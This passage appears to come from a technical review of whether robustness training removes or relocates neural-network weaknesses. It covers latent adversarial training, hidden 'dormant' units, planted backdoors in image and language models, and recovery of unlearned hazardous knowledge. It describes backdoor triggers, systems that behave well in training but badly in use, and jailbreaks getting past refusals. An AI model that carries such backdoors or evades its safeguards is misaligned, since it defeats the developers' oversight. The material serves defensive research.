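3. Two networks can behave identically on all of those activations and differently elsewhere, as the networks with and without h₂ do.

So neither the loss nor the accuracy directly leads training to remove a weakness outside its search. Training may still remove one, because the same weights affect many activations and weight decay shrinks weights that serve no purpose.

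If the network's accuracy depends on fragile patterns, training will reduce that accuracy, replace the patterns with robust ones that provide the same information, or leave a weakness that the training attacks miss. If no classifier can match the accuracy without the fragile patterns, there are no robust substitutes. The network then can't keep its accuracy and also move the weakness to where no input can reach it, because an attacker can alter any fragile evidence that the network gets from the pixels.

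With the grey pictures, for example, once an attacker with a budget of 3/255 has made the two types identical, they produce the same activations in every layer, so the network can't tell them apart however it is arranged internally. Training can miss such a weakness only if the training attacks are too weak, for instance because their budget is too small, and a stronger attack on the pixels would still expose it.

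If accuracy does not depend on the fragile pattern, training can either delete the weakness or disconnect it from the input. Suppose that before adversarial training, the network with the extra unit computed

$$\text{score}=x+r\,w\,q,\qquad w=1,\quad r=99$$

where w is the weight from q to the hidden unit and r is the weight from that unit to the score. An attacker can use q, and training can prevent this by reducing either weight to zero. Setting r to zero deletes the weakness. Setting w to zero gives the network described earlier, which still has the weight of 99. Both networks give the same score for every input, so they have the same training loss.

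In this example, gradient descent disconnects the weakness instead of deleting it. The gradient for w is proportional to r, and the gradient for r is proportional to w, so w initially changes 99 times as fast as r. With very small steps, r² − w² stays at 9,800, so r is still about 98.99 when w reaches zero. If w had started at 99 and r at 1, training would have deleted the weakness. The calculation leaves out weight decay, which would gradually shrink r, and it doesn't show which outcome is more common in large networks.

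Superposition also allows both outcomes. Training can make a network drop features or move their directions further apart, which reduces interference regardless of what produces the activations, though dropping useful features may lower accuracy. Training can instead make the earlier layers less responsive to small pixel changes while the feature directions stay the same.

In the tight-frame example with five features per dimension, changing the feature strengths by 0.5 could move a readout by 1.12. If training limits the change an attacker can make to the feature strengths through the pixels to 0.2, the readout moves by at most 0.45. An experimenter who edits the feature strengths directly by 0.5 can still move it by 1.12. But an edit of 0.5 to the crowded layer's own activations moves the readout by at most 0.5, because the interference arises when the network packs the features into that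 layer.

### Whether an unreachable weakness is harmless

If no input can activate a weakness, an attacker who controls only the input can't exploit it. But a developer usually knows only that the tested inputs did not activate it.

Suppose the extra unit computes ReLU(q − 0.1), and the training attacks changed q by at most 0.1, so the unit stayed at zero throughout training. If a new camera raises q to 0.12, the unit outputs 0.02 and the score rises by 1.98. A score of −1 then becomes +0.98, and the answer is wrong although nobody attacked the network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted similar units in four language models. They set each unit's threshold slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced, so the models' decisions on those prompts did not change.

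An edit can also seem harmless when tested in one context but change the network's output in another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which an edit activates a unit that is silent on all natural data. The edited network answers A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, the network would not answer C at a context value of 0.8.

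Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, can reconnect a weakness to the input. Suppose q predicts the label in the new data, and earlier training left w at 0 and r at 99. If the first step of gradient descent raises w by only 0.01, q gets a weight of 0.99 in the score. If earlier training had instead left w at 1 and r at 0, the same step would give q only about a ten-thousandth as much weight. The disconnected weakness therefore returns much more easily, even though the two networks behaved identically before fine-tuning.

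Editing the weights can have a similar effect. Researchers can change facts that a language model has learned by making a simple change to its weights, called a rank-one edit. Makelov and colleagues show that changing the model's activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. They also found that an edit can work by activating a dormant direction, even if the edited weights did not store the fact. After the edit, an ordinary prompt can produce an effect that previously required changing the activations.

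Developers also deliberately edit a language model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to give it a different persona. In activation steering, they do this by adding a vector to the activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. A model accepts only a finite number of prompts up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points. The usual steering vectors have zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto one of these points.

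The proof does not rule out a prompt whose activations come close to the steered ones, and such a prompt might produce similar behaviour. Mishra and colleagues searched for the closest match to the steered activations in three small models, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The search usually returned the original prompt, which still produced the ordinary response. They conclude that a successful edit to a model's activations is not evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. This is reassuring if users can reach the model only through text, but it offers no protection if the weights are public, because anyone can then edit the activations.

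### Which internal states an adversary may create

If training on attacked inputs misses some weaknesses, a developer can attack the activations during training instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn proposes this method for AI systems that might behave well during training but badly in use. An adversary edits the system's activations to raise the loss, and the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss under that edit. In the notation used for adversarial training, the aim is

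$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in C} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where h_θ(x) is the activations of the chosen layer, g_θ is the rest of the network, and C is the set of edits that the adversary may make.

For example, a system might behave badly only when its input contains the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. A developer who cannot solve the problem cannot include the solution in the training data. But if the solution would trigger the behavior by changing certain activations inside the network, the adversary can change those activations directly. The dangerous activations are reachable, because some input produces them, but a search over inputs would be unlikely to find that input.

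The adversary can easily be too strong. If the aim is to stop a language model from producing a certain word, an adversary with access to the last layer can raise that word's score. No safeguard in an earlier layer could prevent this, so the model would learn nothing useful. Jermyn therefore suggests keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

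A fixed limit on how much the adversary can change each unit can also make the adversary too weak. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the switch might be a single unit with a very large value, which small edits could not flip. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the adversary could make a few large edits or many small ones. Jermyn replied that the limit should depend on the network's weights. In a network with N units per layer, d layers, and inputs and weights of about 1, the activations can grow to roughly Nᵈ, which is a million for 100 units and three layers. Jermyn also suggested a tighter limit based on how much each layer can enlarge its input.

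Under a fixed limit on the size of edits, a network could multiply its activations by 100 and divide its output weights by 100, which would make every permitted edit 100 times less effective without changing the network's behaviour. Limits based on the weights help with this problem, but they do not ensure that some input can produce the edited activation. In the network with the extra unit, even a tiny edit to h₂ produces an activation that no input can.

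*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) describes a related problem in training that uses a larger approximation of the reachable set. If the approximation is too loose, strong internal attacks are easy to find, but they lie far from its edge, so training against them does not necessarily make the approximation more precise.

An internal attack can also have a larger effect than any natural change in the activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied edits that copy activations from one prompt to another in language models. In one model, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Because the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, the rest of the state must have moved the answer back by about twice the whole effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute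 most of the excess to a training objective that rewards larger effects, and they recommend comparing each learned edit with the effect of copying the whole state.

Still, an adversary that searches the activations can find weaknesses that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Liu and Chen trained edits to change a model's choice between "he" and "she". Between 81% and 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the planted units, except where the planted pathway kept every unit within its normal range. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on units outside their normal range. A more restricted search found possible cases in one model, where about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task depended on such units. These results do not rule out other hidden weaknesses, because the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases that used unusual combinations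 of normal values.

Latent adversarial training also constrains only the edits it searches. Another commenter on Jermyn's essay worried that the training would make a network's internal computations "encrypted", so that the weakness would remain but the adversary could no longer find it. Jermyn agreed that the training encourages activations that are harder to attack, but hoped that the network would become robust rather than just harder to search.

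## Whether robustness training removes vulnerability or moves it

An adversarially trained network can resist attacks on its input pixels and still fail when an experimenter slightly changes its hidden activations. Training may have moved the weakness from the input to the hidden layers, or those layers may have been fragile from the start. If training moved the weakness, more training against pixel attacks could make the hidden layers more fragile. Otherwise, they are no more fragile than before, but something other than a tested attack could still make them fail.

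### Fragile hidden layers in robust image classifiers

The earliest direct evidence is from 2019. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues split adversarially trained networks in two at a hidden layer. The first part turns a picture into that layer's activations, and the second part turns those activations into class scores. The researchers ran PGD on the activations instead of the pixels and measured how often the second part still gave the right class.

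They set the limit on the edits at each layer from the effect of ordinary attacks:

$$\varepsilon_i\;\propto\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\|h_i(x)-h_i(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\|_\infty$$

Here x is a test picture and x_adv is the same picture after an attack on its pixels. The norm measures the change in the unit that the attack changes most. The limit scales with the layer's activations, so rescaling alone can't make a layer look fragile.

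On all five datasets, the hidden layers were less robust than the whole network. Accuracy generally fell as the edits moved deeper into the network, then partly recovered in the last few layers. The recovery might occur because fewer layers remain to amplify an edit.

The limit still gives an attack on the hidden activations an advantage. Suppose an attack on the pixels changes one of a layer's 1,000 units by 1 and the other 999 by 0.1, which is a change with an ℓ2 size of about 3.3. With a limit of 1 per unit, an attack on the layer itself can change all 1,000 units by 1, for an ℓ2 size of about 32, and can freely choose the sign of each change. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the stronger attack rather than from weakness in the layer.

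Kumari and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for one to five passes through the data, attacking both the pixels and one hidden layer's activations. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of extra training against pixel attacks only. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy, pixels only | Standard accuracy, pixels and hidden layer | Robust accuracy, pixels only | Robust accuracy, pixels and hidden layer |
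|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.27% | 87.80% | 47.12% | 53.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38% | 60.94% | 22.72% | 27.03% |
| SVHN | 91.88% | 91.65% | 54.58% | 60.23% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.83% | 89.86% | 17.52% | 22.00% |
| MNIST | 98.40% | 98.38% | 93.75% | 94.21% |

Adding random noise to the activations instead changed robust accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the gains came from training against harmful edits rather than from disturbing the layer in general. The table shows the best layer for each dataset, but choosing one of four layers at random for each training step on CIFAR-10 still gave 53.50% robust accuracy. The training also made most hidden layers more robust to direct edits.

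Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points on CIFAR-100, and standard accuracy also rose by about half a point. This is evidence that these networks didn't need the vulnerability that fine-tuning removed. We can conclude little from it about whether accuracy depends on the fragile patterns that adversarial training had already removed. The CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 87.25% before fine-tuning, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network, and fine-tuning recovered only a small part of that loss. On Restricted ImageNet, robustness also increased, but standard accuracy fell by about two points.

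### Whether a change in the pixels can reach the weakness

A hidden weakness matters more for security if an attacker can exploit it through the input. Kumari and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would reproduce harmful changes to hidden activations. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 90.78% under this attack and 92.52% under PGD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%, and on CIFAR-10 the new attack was no stronger than PGD. The attack worked best through the first or second layer they tested, although changing activations directly did more damage in deeper layers. Either small pixel changes can't produce most of the harmful changes in deeper layers, or this search failed to find the pixel changes that do.

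In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) used hidden layers to guide a stronger pixel attack on 20 published CIFAR-10 defences. Some defences failed almost completely. The attack reduced one defence's robust accuracy from a reported 77.68% to 0.21%. AutoAttack, which uses only the network's output, had already reduced it to 1.35%, so most of that weakness could be found without using the hidden layers.

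For the 12 most robust defences, the new attack lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points more than AutoAttack did. TRADES, for example, was 53.08% accurate under AutoAttack and 52.94% under the new attack. The new attack used up to 100,000 passes through the network per picture, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. These defences may have fragile hidden layers, but by changing pixels the new attack found few weaknesses that AutoAttack had missed.

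Two years later, Jin, Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference in networks they trained themselves (*Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*). Their TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 43.38% under AutoAttack and 42.02% under the attack of Yu and colleagues. Their network trained with MART, a related method, had accuracies of 44.36% and 40.14%. The size of the gap evidently depends on the network's training.

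The researchers suggest that adversarial training has "blind zones" because its attacks all try to raise the same loss, which depends only on the network's output. Their measurements inside the networks give this idea some support. The attacks guided by hidden layers caused more errors than PGD but moved the last convolutional layer's activations a shorter distance on average. The researchers also classified attacked pictures by comparing their activations with the average activations for each class, and this method was right more often than the network itself. Many of the harmful activations therefore still resembled those of the correct class, so the blind zones may lie close to ordinary activations.

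Jin and colleagues extended adversarial training to include attacks that cause only small shifts in the hidden layers, and penalised variation in the activations of images from the same class. They combined this with three existing methods: PGD training, TRADES, and adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks, including AutoAttack and the attack guided by hidden layers.

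| Network and original method | Standard accuracy, original | Standard accuracy, extended | Lowest robust accuracy, original | Lowest robust accuracy, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 81.32% | 81.77% | 37.05% | 42.52% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.45% | 82.25% | 42.02% | 43.69% |
| ResNet-18, weight perturbation | 82.97% | 82.68% | 46.14% | 47.64% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 83.52% | 84.22% | 41.71% | 43.75% |
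| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.25% | 84.90% | 45.31% | 48.28% |
| Wide ResNet, weight perturbation | 84.16% | 84.50% | 48.61% | 51.44% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 to 5.5 points, while standard accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction. The networks therefore did not need this part of their vulnerability to be accurate either. Before the extended training, the attack guided by hidden layers was the strongest of the six attacks on every network in the table. Afterwards, AutoAttack was stronger on five of the networks. The extended training had closed the gap it targeted, but these tests can't rule out other blind zones.

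In a different experiment, Yu and colleagues attached a small classifier to each block of hidden layers and trained these classifiers on attacked pictures along with the network's output. Standard accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%, while robust accuracy under their strongest attack barely changed, from 41.05% to 41.26%. So a network can regain some of the standard accuracy it loses in adversarial training without becoming less robust, though the experiment compared only two networks.

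The same experiment is a reason for caution about the 2019 gains. The first of these two networks had 47.06% accuracy under PGD, about six points higher than under the stronger attack. That overestimate is nearly as large as the 6.7-point gain that Kumari and colleagues measured with PGD on CIFAR-10. They also found an advantage under attacks that don't use the network's gradients, which makes a false gain less likely, but a test with AutoAttack would be more convincing.

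### Latent adversarial training in larger models

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used hidden edits for a purpose closer to Jermyn's. They did not assume that an attacker could change the activations. They wanted to prevent failures for which the developer has no example input, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Their method repeats four steps:

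1. Run a batch of training examples through the first part of the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Use PGD to find an edit to those activations, within a size limit, that raises the loss.
3. Find the lowest and highest values among the batch's unedited activations, and set any edited value outside this range back to the nearer end.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss under the edit.

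The third step should keep the edits away from irrelevant parts of activation space, but it can't ensure that an input could produce each edit. In the toy network with the extra unit, the first unit ranges from −1 to 1 and the extra unit is always 0. If both units shared a range of −1 to 1, the adversary could still move the extra unit to 0.02, which no input can do. Casper and colleagues accept that some edits are unreachable. They think the wider search lets the method cover failures that developers haven't found.

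They tested the method on a ResNet-50 in which they planted eight backdoors. Four used a small patch as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. They then fine-tuned the network for one pass over clean ImageNet pictures, using pixel attacks, hidden attacks or random changes to the activations. They varied the size of the attacks and saved the network at several points in each run.

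Training against hidden attacks produced all the best combinations of standard accuracy and robustness, both for the backdoors and for 18 kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of training. It improved the overall trade-off by 68% more than training against pixel attacks did for the unseen attacks and the patch backdoors, but by only 1.5% more for the natural-feature backdoors. Training against pixel attacks left most saved versions of the network less robust to the unseen attacks than before. Robustness training can therefore reduce one vulnerability and increase another, although here both are vulnerabilities to changes in the picture.

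The results for text were less consistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, hidden attacks had an advantage of only about 1% over attacks on the word vectors. In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, hidden attacks removed planted backdoors better than attacks on the word vectors after fine-tuning on one dataset, but worse after fine-tuning on another. In some settings, every method the researchers tried made a backdoor stronger. The results also depended on the choice of layer, and the researchers found no principled way to choose the size of the edits.

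Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific target. For a harmful request x, let y be a refusal and ỹ a harmful answer. The adversary looks for the edit δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the trainer then makes the refusal more likely under that edit:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\, L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

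Here f_θ is the part of the model before the edit and g_θ is the part after it. In practice the training loss also pushes the model away from the harmful answer. The adversary edits the activations for the request but not the answer, usually at four layers spread through the model. To protect ordinary performance, the researchers also trained on harmless conversations or penalised changes in the model's answers to them.

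For Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added attacks on the word vectors and on four hidden layers. They tested each model with plain harmful requests and with five kinds of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
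|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Successful harmful requests, average of six tests | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Successful harmful requests, worst of six tests | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |

The internal attacks cut the remaining failures by about two-thirds but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. This comparison doesn't show how much of either effect came from the hidden layers, because the method also attacked the word vectors. The researchers could still get past the trained model's refusals with handwritten prompts.

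Attacking hidden activations during training also helped remove backdoors whose triggers were unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored language models to prefer harmless answers, then scored the safety of their answers. For one model, the average score with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 when they added the attacks. When the trigger was absent, the score was 3.92 with the attacks and 4.13 without them. The training still required examples of harmful text.

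Their experiments on unlearning test more directly whether training removes something or only hides it. They trained models to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then fine-tuned them repeatedly on two examples of the material they were meant to forget. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without attacks on hidden activations, and 59.9% in models trained with them. The attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it must still have been in the weights, since two examples could not have taught it again. With one unlearning method, adding the attacks also lowered scores on MMLU by 1.2 points and on AGIEval, a test based on human exams, by 2.1 points.

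Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that hidden attacks remove the computations behind harmful behaviour. They tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and they measured behaviour, not the fragility of particular layers.

More recent work changes the training examples or the way hidden activations are altered. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) attacks a model's hidden activations while training it on 66 statements about personality traits. It reports that earlier latent adversarial training used about 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones. The personality statements mention no harms, so a drop in harmful answers would be evidence that the method generalises to failures outside its training. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) proposes adversarial training on simulated activations of a jailbroken model.

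### Moved or left behind

A fragile hidden layer in a robust network doesn't show that training moved anything. Kumari and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If L_h and L_g are the constants of the two parts of a network, the constant of the whole network satisfies

$$L_f\le L_g\,L_h$$

Suppose L_h is 2 and L_g is 5 in an ordinary network, so the whole network can magnify a change by at most 10. If adversarial training lowers L_h to 0.2 and leaves L_g at 5, the limit falls to 1. The network is now much harder to attack through its pixels, but the second part is still just as sensitive to direct edits to the hidden activations.

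If training had instead changed the constants to 0.05 and 20, the limit would also be 1, but the second part would look four times as sensitive as in the ordinary network. That difference alone wouldn't show that the weakness had moved, because rescaling the hidden activations by a factor of 4 could produce the same constants without changing any of the network's answers. The comparison therefore has to account for the layer's scale.

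A fair test would therefore compare the same layer in networks of the same design, some trained ordinarily and some adversarially. For each network, the experimenter would find the smallest edit to the layer's activations that changes the answer, then divide its size by the average distance between the activations of two ordinary pictures. Suppose the smallest edit is 0.5 and the average distance is 10 in the ordinary network, compared with 0.2 and 2 in the robust one. The robust network's edit is smaller, but its ratio is 0.10 rather than 0.05, so its layer is less fragile. A lower ratio than the ordinary network's would suggest that adversarial training had made the layer more fragile, and an equal ratio would suggest that it had made the layer no less fragile.

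The experimenter would need several networks of each type, because two ordinary networks with different starting weights may also differ. Edits in directions that ordinary pictures never use would have to be treated separately. The search would also have to work equally well on both types, because training might make harmful edits harder to find without removing them.

Kumari and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They estimated the Lipschitz constants of ordinary and adversarially trained networks near test pictures. Adversarial training lowered the constant for the whole network, but not consistently for the parts from a hidden layer to the output. This doesn't support the claim that training generally makes hidden layers more vulnerable. However, they used random noise instead of deliberately chosen perturbations and did not correct for the scale of the activations. Their better-known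 result, the low accuracy under hidden attacks, compares the hidden layers of a robust network with its own input, so it can't show what training changed.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) indirectly supports the idea that adversarial training leaves some weaknesses in place. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained different parts of image classifiers on ordinary and attacked images. Vulnerability to pixel attacks was associated with the early layers, and retraining only the later layers did not make a network robust. If adversarial training mainly repairs the early layers, the later ones could stay fragile without becoming more so. However, the study measured only attacks on pixels, not how the later layers respond to direct edits to their activations.

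Other studies of individual layers measure how far an attack on the pixels moves the activations. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) identifies the layers that respond most and penalises that response during training. It reports more robust networks and less vulnerable layers. A smaller response at a layer shows that the part of the network before that layer has improved, but not whether the part after it is still weak. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) also compares the activations of clean and attacked pictures, but leaves networks designed for robustness to future work.

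Gorton and Lewis made the clearest comparison of hidden representations, using toy networks, and found about half as much interference between features after adversarial training. Training therefore reduced a hidden weakness in those networks instead of moving it. The toy network with the disconnected unit shows the other outcome. Training cut the unit off from the input, but flipping the answer took an edit of almost the same size before and after. For real image classifiers, the evidence suggests that training left weaknesses behind rather than moving them, but none of these studies makes the normalised comparison that could decide between the two explanations.
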